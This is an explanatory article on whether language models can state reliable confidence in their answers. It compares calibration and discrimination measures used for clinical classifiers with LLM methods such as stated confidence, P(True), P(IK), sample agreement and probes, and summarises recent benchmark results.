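# Can language models report their own uncertainty, and do validation methods for clinical classifiers apply to them?

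## What does it mean for a model to know how reliable it is?

A confidence estimate is a number or phrase that gives the chance that a prediction is right. Weather forecasters, doctors and many statistical models make such estimates. Checking them requires a record of many predictions and their outcomes. For example, a forecaster's 80% estimates are reliable if it rains on eight of every ten days that were given an 80% chance of rain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have renewed interest in the subject because anyone can ask one in ordinary words how sure it is and get a reply. The subject is pressing in medicine because people increasingly put clinical questions to these models. Medical statisticians had already worked out in some detail how to test older models that classify scans or predict risks.

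### One question, two kinds of answer

A patient who arrives at an emergency department short of breath may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. A classifier receives the CT scan and returns "pulmonary embolism, 0.82". A language model receives a written account of the symptoms and test results and writes that an embolism is the most likely cause, that pneumonia remains possible, and that the team should consider anticoagulants. Both outputs may lead to the same treatment, but the classifier assigns its probability to the diagnosis, while the language model assigns probabilities to the words or word fragments that could come next in its text.

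The classifier chooses from a list of labels that its developers fixed in advance, here "embolism" and "no embolism". Its training consists of scans with known diagnoses. For a new scan the network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit and written *z*, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The 0.82 is therefore the probability of a label, given the scan. *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) tests a real system like this on 1,038 patients in Dresden. The system returns one probability that any embolism is present and further probabilities for its position.

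A language model uses the same function on a different list. The entries are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and there are tens of thousands of them or more. The model computes a probability for every token as the next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a prompt *x*, the probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid x) = \prod_i p(\text{token}_i \mid x, \text{earlier tokens})$$

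The product of a reply's token probabilities is the probability of its exact wording. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, even if its medical content is correct. The same meaning can also be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token probability gives the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. The same is true of a diagnosis that can be written as "PE", "pulmonary embolism" or "a clot in the lung". Multiple-choice questions are the exception, because the answer is a single letter and its token probability works much like a classifier's score.

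Unlike the scan classifier, a language model lets the user ask it a second question. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) distinguish asking a model directly for its confidence from inferring that confidence from token probabilities. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) used a simple form of the direct method in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They had six models answer 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, then sent each question back with the model's answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

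The claim examined here is that people can ask a generative model how reliable it is but cannot ask a classifier. The model does reply, but it generates a reply such as "82" token by token, like any other text. Nothing in that procedure forces the number to match how often the model is right, so whether it does has to be measured.

### A classifier's score needs checking too

A classifier's scores can also be unreliable. The softmax makes them add up to one but does not guarantee that they match observed frequencies. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that most image and document classifiers of the time had scores out of line with their accuracy. In a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points, with confidence well above accuracy. They argued that a network that already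 labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the error measure used in training by becoming more confident, and that large networks have the capacity to keep doing so.

Developers can correct this by recalibrating the model. They set aside labelled cases not used in training, compare the scores with the outcomes on those cases, and fit a small correction. Temperature scaling, the method that did best in Guo and colleagues' image tests, divides every logit by a single fitted number, *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards an even split. With *T* = 2, the embolism score of 0.82 would become 0.68. The highest-scoring label stays the highest, so accuracy does not change. In the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the average gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

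Those figures are out of date, and the direction of the error has since changed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found newer image models better calibrated than their predecessors. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) then found that the next generation tends to be underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of these networks, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of images correctly with an average gap of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. When Hekler and colleagues deliberately degraded the images, every correction they tried on a network called EVA made its scores worse at the two most severe levels of corruption. The ordering of the networks changed again on four sets of medical images. A correction holds for cases like those used to produce it, so a hospital with different scanners or patients has reason to check it again.

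### Calibration and discrimination

The same test works for both kinds of model once every case has a score between 0 and 1 and an outcome marked 1 or 0. For the scan classifier, the outcome is normally whether the patient has the disease. For a language model's confidence, it is whether the answer was right, which is easy to judge for a multiple-choice question and much harder for a paragraph. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an evaluator must first reduce a paragraph to "correct" or "incorrect", which loses some nuance.

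A reliable confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. A score discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, or patients with the disease above those without.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence, giving larger groups more weight:

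$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie worth half:

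$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 50 of them 90% confidence, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 60% confidence, and 30 of those are right. The 90% group is 80% accurate, a gap of 0.10, and the 60% group has no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.05. For the Brier score, the squared error is 0.01 for each of the 40 right answers at 90%, 0.81 for each of the 10 wrong ones, 0.16 for each of the 30 right answers at 60%, and 0.36 for each of the 20 wrong ones. These add up to 20.5, so the score is 0.205. For AUROC, the 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and the lower in 300. The other 1,000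 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

Now keep the same 100 answers and change only the confidence.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 80% and 60%, after recalibration | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 100% for right answers, 99% for wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.294 | 1.00 |

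A model that gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 70 of the 100 answers are right, but its scores can't help anyone find the 30 wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reading ECE by itself for this reason. The last row shows the opposite problem, with an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). The scores rank the answers perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be wrong every time. Recalibration moves a model from the first row to the second, but it cannot raise AUROC if it keeps the scores in the same order.

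Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) found something close to the constant forecaster in hospital data. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, they gave Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B the records of 660 patients and asked, as a choice between "A. Yes" and "B. No", whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. The token probabilities for the answers always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and their average AUROC was 0.499, no better than chance. Yet for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, their ECE was 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records. For heart failure, which only 11% had, the near-constant score was far from the true rate and ECE rose above 0.2. Asking the models to state a percentage in words ranked patients little better, with an average AUROC of 0.509. The study illustrates how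 a score that hardly depends on the patient can still have a respectable ECE, but it is weak evidence about present ability because both models are far behind those of 2026.

Conversely, a model can discriminate well and still give inaccurate probabilities. The embolism classifier that Hahlbohm and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.94, flagging 80% of the patients who had an embolism and clearing 97% of those who did not. These figures do not establish that 82 of 100 patients with a score of 0.82 have a clot. The reference labels used to check the scores can also be wrong. Five patients labelled as clear had scores above 0.75, and a second review found emboli in two of them. By contrast, *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism* reports both an AUROC of 0.87 and the ratio of observed to expected cases for a risk model of the same disease, built from the pooled data of earlier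 studies. That ratio was 0.99 overall, but in a new study it could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.55 to 1.79.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but steer even the women at highest risk away from the surgery they need.

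The summary numbers also have weaknesses. ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If 35 of the 60% answers in the example had been right instead of 30, two separate groups would give an ECE of 0.10, but a single group of all 100 would give 0, because overconfidence in one half would cancel underconfidence in the other. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and on average no forecast beats the true probabilities. But Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a low score does not prove good calibration. The score also depends on the cases. A forecaster who knew that every patient had exactly a 10% risk would average 0.09, while one who knew that every patient had a 50% risk would average 0.25, so comparing models' Brier scores makes sense only on the same cases.

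A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily show that one model judges its own reliability better than another. A model that finds a task easy has more information for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so its higher AUROC may reflect only its skill at the task. Servajean and Servajean therefore use a measure from psychology called meta-d′, the level of skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual skill, d′, gives the share of the available information that the ratings use. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. Every ratio was above 0.5 and clearly below 1, so by this measure the models' confidence ratings carry information about their errors but don't use all that is available. On the deleted-word task,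 GPT-5 had more than twice the skill of the other two, but its lead in the ratio was too small to be conclusive.

### What the percentage refers to

Uncertainty about one answer concerns whether the model is right about a particular case, such as whether a patient in the emergency department has a clot. Uncertainty about a kind of task concerns how often the model is right about such cases. A score is useful for judging one answer if it has discrimination, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time on a kind of question and attaches 70% to every answer, the score matches its success rate exactly but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters argue that people working with a language model need both the chance that a given answer is correct and some indication of whether the model will cope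 with an unfamiliar task.

Calibration can vary with the kind of task. In the test by Boie and colleagues, ECE averaged over the six models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, a spread that a single pooled figure would have hidden. Part of that spread may be due to noise or harder questions, because each specialty had only 100 questions and the test did not control for difficulty.

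Uncertainty about a patient's future is different, because the outcome has not happened yet. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that if a person's five-year risk of death is 0.3, about 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics will die within five years, and nobody can tell which. We can be completely confident that the risk is 0.3 and still not know whether the person will die. The estimate of the risk can also be uncertain. For one hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, a tool called CRASH gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. A heart-attack model that Riley and colleagues built from only 500 patients gave one person a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is too wide to guide a decision.

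A language model can mix different kinds of uncertainty in one sentence, for instance by saying that a patient's five-year risk of death is 30% and that it is 90% sure of this estimate. Testing the 30% requires following a group of similar patients for five years. The 90% is harder to test because nobody observes an individual's true risk, and someone would first have to decide how close an estimate must be to count as right.

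## How can a language model be asked how sure it is?

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which drug reverses heparin, a common anticoagulant, and the model correctly answers "protamine". Researchers can get a confidence for that answer by asking the model "how sure are you?", reading its token probabilities, asking the same question many times, or training a predictor on the network's internal activations. These methods can give very different results for the same answer, partly because the results are probabilities of different events.

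### Six numbers for one answer

The simplest method is stated confidence, where the model is asked to include its confidence in its reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The model might write "protamine" and "0.9". It can also pick a phrase from a list, such as "likely" or "almost certain", but someone then has to convert the phrase to a number. Tian and colleagues took their conversions from a social media survey of 123 people. Both versions add a few words to the reply and need no access to the model beyond its text.

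A second method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The new prompt contains the question, the proposed answer "protamine" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researcher reads the probability that the output layer gives to option A as a measure of the model's confidence, so the model does not have to write a number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this probability P(True). The method requires one more short request and access to token probabilities. It also works for an answer that somebody else wrote.

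Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before they tried. They called the predicted probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question, marked them, and trained the model to predict the share that were right. If 20 of 30 answers to the heparin question named protamine, the target would be about 0.67. This training takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model's weights, but afterwards the model only has to read a question to give its estimate.

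Token probability requires no extra computation, because the model already computes it while generating the answer. The product of the tokens' probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. If "protamine" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

Researchers can measure sample agreement by asking the model the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on. If eight of ten replies say protamine and two say vitamin K, agreement is 0.8. The researcher must decide whether "protamine" and "protamine sulfate" count as the same answer, and semantic entropy addresses this problem for longer text. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times still has an agreement of 1.0.

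A probe uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers record the activations *h* for many answers that they have already marked right or wrong, then fit a simple classifier:

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *w* and *b* are fitted numbers, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Running a fitted probe takes almost no compute, but building one requires marked answers and access to the model's weights.

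| Method | Extra cost | Access needed | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few words | Text | This answer is right or, if asked beforehand, the coming answer will be |
| P(True) | One short request | Token probabilities | The proposed answer is right |
| P(IK) | Many marked samples and training; then one reading of the question | Weights | An answer sampled from this model will be right |
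| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | The model writes this wording after this prompt |
| Sample agreement | Several more full answers | Text | Another attempt gives the same answer |
| Probe | Marked answers and a small fit; then almost none | Weights | The answer is right, by the marking used to fit the probe |

The choice of method can matter a great deal. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to guessing. A measure of how spread out the first token's probabilities were reached 0.701, and a probe on the last layer reached 0.805. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that figure comes from counting how many of the ten were correct according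 to the answer key, while a user without the key can only count how many agree with each other.

### The founding experiments

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested P(True) on models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all trained only to predict text. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 worked examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap was wider for larger models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further, though less on long answers than on short ones.

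In the P(IK) experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It reached 0.928 on arithmetic, which this training did not include, but only 0.606 on story completion. Training on four kinds of task raised the story-completion figure to 0.853. The P(IK) score also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

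A P(IK) score could reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only it got right and 0.409 on the others. The score therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the differences are small, at about 0.06.

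The main limitation found in later work is that these results hold less well for the models people now use, which have had post-training after their initial training to teach them to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The ECE of P(True) was higher after post-training in all six, rising from 0.027 to 0.113 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.043 to 0.318 in Gemma 3 27B. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in a brief test of a post-trained model, where temperature scaling with *T* = 2.5 largely corrected it.

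Asking a model "do you know the answer?" is much easier than training P(IK), but the reply can contradict what the model does when asked the question directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?". In another example, the model declined to answer the direct question, then gave a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version. Further training made the two kinds of reply more consistent.

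Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to write its confidence as text. Their experiment used 21 kinds of arithmetic task. For each type and difficulty of addition and subtraction problem, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that percentage as the confidence it should state. They trained it on about 10,000 such examples, then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below a given limit.

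On the questions with several correct answers, the trained model's Brier score was 0.220, against 0.374 for token probability and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, which was worse than token probability (0.104) and about the same as a constant guess. Elsewhere the paper gives the trained model's two scores as 0.290 and 0.127. With those figures, the differences change in size, but the model still beats token probability only on the questions with several correct answers.

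The training labels also affect what the percentage means. Every problem of one type carried the same label, so "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low confidence just because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. The model therefore learned its success rate on a type of problem, although users would read the number as a judgement of one answer. The words used to express confidence mattered little, and results were slightly better when Lin and colleagues replaced "lowest" to "highest" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam".

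Later experiments confirm that training can make stated confidence more informative, though the result is sometimes crude. After a first, pre-registered attempt failed, Cacioli trained Gemma on targets derived from repeated samples and raised its AUROC on new trivia questions from 0.554 to 0.774. The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

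Tian and colleagues asked whether chat models needed any such training. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia was 0.078 when they estimated the model's probabilities and 0.024 when they asked it to state its confidence as a number. On science questions, asking for a number reduced ECE only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.056. Asking the models to express confidence in phrases worked about as well as asking for numbers. However, Claude 1 was worse calibrated on science questions when it stated a number than when they estimated its probabilities.

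Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sample agreement, which is the share of ten sampled answers to a question that matched the most common one. They used sample agreement because several of the models did not provide token probabilities. People often cite the study as showing that stated confidence is better than token probability, which it did not measure.

Later comparisons disagree about which method is best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probability. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when that text was the bare question and 0.757 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence.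 Across five open models and four sets of questions, the change in text reversed which method was better in 8 of the 20 combinations. So Tian and colleagues' finding that chat models can state a useful confidence without special training has held up better than any general ranking of the methods, although it has exceptions, such as untrained Gemma.

### Wording, scale and timing

Rewording the request without changing its meaning may have little effect on the model's answers. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two versions of a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. This shows that the scores stayed in roughly the same order, but the correlations would also be high if one wording raised every score by 0.1.

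The apparent author of the answer has a larger effect. Chat models receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers as either the user's or the model's, then asked the model for its confidence. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

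A model's confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang found that open models' confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a correct trivia answer than for another accepted form, but only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. Someone who uses stated confidence to check answers from another source could therefore be measuring familiar phrasing as much as correctness.

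The choice of scale can affect how sure a model says it is. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2's most common reply was 95, and Gemini's was 100. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five, which make up only a fifth of the numbers on that scale.

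Dai and Wang used the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ to measure how much of the available information the ratings reflected. For every model, this ratio was highest on a scale from 0 to 20, though it rose only from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. A scale from 60 to 100 was clearly harmful and cut GPT-5.2's ratio to 0.69, because the ratings clustered even closer to the top. The benefit of the 0 to 20 scale is less certain than this harm, because the calculation counts a rating as high only above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. Each scale offers different values near that point, so some of the gain may come from the cut-off. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, telling the model to act as a careful forecaster made almost no difference.

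*CALIBER* distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is right. A model could reasonably state 80% confidence on the heparin question beforehand, then answer "vitamin K" with 20% confidence. Scoring both numbers against that one answer treats them as estimates of the same event, but the first would be better tested against the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

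Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after they answered factual, logical and mathematical questions. In nearly all settings, confidence given after the answer was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that are not apparent from the question.

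Calibration can also depend on whether the model is asked for a probability along with the question or in a later message. Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.068 on trivia when ChatGPT gave one guess and its probability together, and 0.131 when they asked for the probability in a second message. The difference disappeared when ChatGPT gave two guesses instead of one. A reported calibration figure therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

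### What still works with commercial models

Providers of commercial models do not normally release the weights, so an outside user cannot use probes or P(IK). Providers also often restrict access to token probabilities, as *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Stated confidence and sample agreement need only the model's text replies. *Confidence Bench* obtained stated confidence by asking 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a letter and a number from 0 to 100. A user can also approximate P(True) by asking "true or false?" several times and counting the replies. When Tian and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in 2023, the result was worse calibrated than a single stated number on all three sets of questions.

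Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Sampling several answers therefore takes more computation, because each sample requires a full chain of reasoning. Token probability, where a provider supplies it, also becomes harder to interpret, because it is the probability of the answer given the reasoning before it. Once the reasoning has concluded that the drug is protamine, the word "protamine" may have a probability near 1 whether or not the conclusion is correct. Kim and Kang's comparison did not include models that reason first, so it does not show how large this effect is.

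Asking these models to state their confidence is still practical. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) showed the model the question, its answer and its reasoning in a separate request, and asked it to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". An outside user who cannot see the full reasoning can send only the question and the answer, which may produce a different confidence rating.

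A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can use every method in the table. In Kale's tests on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the best probes had a lower ECE than stated confidence did on factual and logical questions, by 0.17 to 0.20, and a higher AUROC, by 0.09 to 0.15. In mathematics, their ECE was only 0.01 to 0.06 lower. Kale fitted and tested these probes on the same kinds of question, so a hospital would need its own clinical questions with marked answers before it could expect a similar gain.

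## Does stated confidence track correctness in current models?

In recent tests outside medicine, stated confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it usually exceeds the models' accuracy. The size of that gap depends heavily on how difficult the questions are.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, meaning that they committed themselves to a plan of analysis in advance. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Averaging the 11 models' results for each set gives a more varied picture:

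| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension from a US college entrance exam (SAT-EN) | 82% | 94% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% |
| Logic puzzles from the US law school entrance exam (LSAT-AR) | 84% | 59% |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% |
| Ready-made answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% |

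The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions. If each set counts equally, mean confidence is 80% and accuracy is 73%.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the 86 logic puzzles, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 82%. The other seven solved only 29% to 45% of the puzzles, yet their mean confidence ranged from 64% to 90%.

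On HaluEval, the models rated answers supplied by Michael and colleagues instead of producing their own. Only 52% of these answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence in them was 96%, and o3's was 54%. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in their experiments that this framing raised confidence, so it may explain some of the overconfidence on HaluEval.

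### A test with known probabilities

Calibration tests usually need many answers before luck averages out. LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed, avoids this problem by asking about people in general. For example, it tells a model that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks for a guess at his age at death, and asks how sure the model is that the guess is within five years of the truth. If the model guesses 78, US life tables give the share of such men who die between 73 and 83. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, that probability is

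$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who has reached the given age survives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that a person of age *i* and the given sex dies before the next birthday. Changing the margin makes the question harder or easier without changing its subject.

The models' mean confidence rose with the margin allowed, but by less than their chance of being right. With a margin of one year, mean confidence was 34.2%, while the guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%.

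Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with a mean ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were only slightly better, with an average 54.2% chance of being right against 52.8%, so their advantage lay in judging those chances. For each 10-point drop in the best possible guess's chance of being right, the chat models' overconfidence grew by about 7 points and the reasoning models' by less than 2. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, barely changed its confidence as questions got harder.

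Some models may have remembered the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and 50% of those from o3, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7. On answers without these signs, Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.084 for the chat model GPT-4o, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the reasoning models were also newer on average, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other improvements.

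### How noise produces the pattern

Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, as Michael and colleagues point out, so it need not reflect vanity or a wish to please.

Suppose that half of a set of questions are easy, and a model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 50% right. The model recognises which kind of question it faces only three times in four. When a question looks easy, the honest confidence is 80%, because three quarters of such questions really are easy and one quarter are hard:

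$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

When a question looks hard, the same calculation gives 60%. A model that states 80% when a question looks easy and 60% when it looks hard is perfectly calibrated. But its mean confidence is 75% on the questions that really are easy, where it is right 90% of the time, and 65% on those that really are hard, where it is right 50% of the time. A researcher who sorts the questions by actual difficulty will find the model underconfident by 15 points on the easy half and overconfident by 15 points on the hard half.

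Noise of this kind does not fully explain the LifeEval results. In the example, the errors cancel, so mean confidence equals accuracy over the whole set. But the chat models in LifeEval had a mean confidence of 66.5% for guesses with a 52.8% chance of being right. The questions also stated the margin, so the models did not have to guess how hard each question was.

This pattern makes a simple correction risky. Lowering every stated confidence by 10 points would help on the true-or-false trivia but make the same models even more underconfident on the science questions.

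### Accuracy and calibration can come apart

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published *Confidence Bench* in July 2026 to test newer models on questions likely to leave them unsure. One of them wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions cover physical scenes, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that someone would need to have been present to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

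The main measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five models scored worse, although all five were right more than half the time.

For seven of the models, the last column shows a further comparison, the Brier score of a forecaster that gives the model's own accuracy, *a*, as its confidence in every answer. This score is *a*(1 − *a*).

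| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
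| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated, though differences between runs could explain the small gap between its ECE and that of Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show more clearly that accuracy does not determine calibration. They were right equally often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was about twice as high, and its stated confidence was no more useful than giving 69% for every answer.

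Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of any model, including the two from the previous Gemini generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. On the questions about unknowable facts, the stronger models were underconfident, tending to state 25% even though they picked the right option more often than that.

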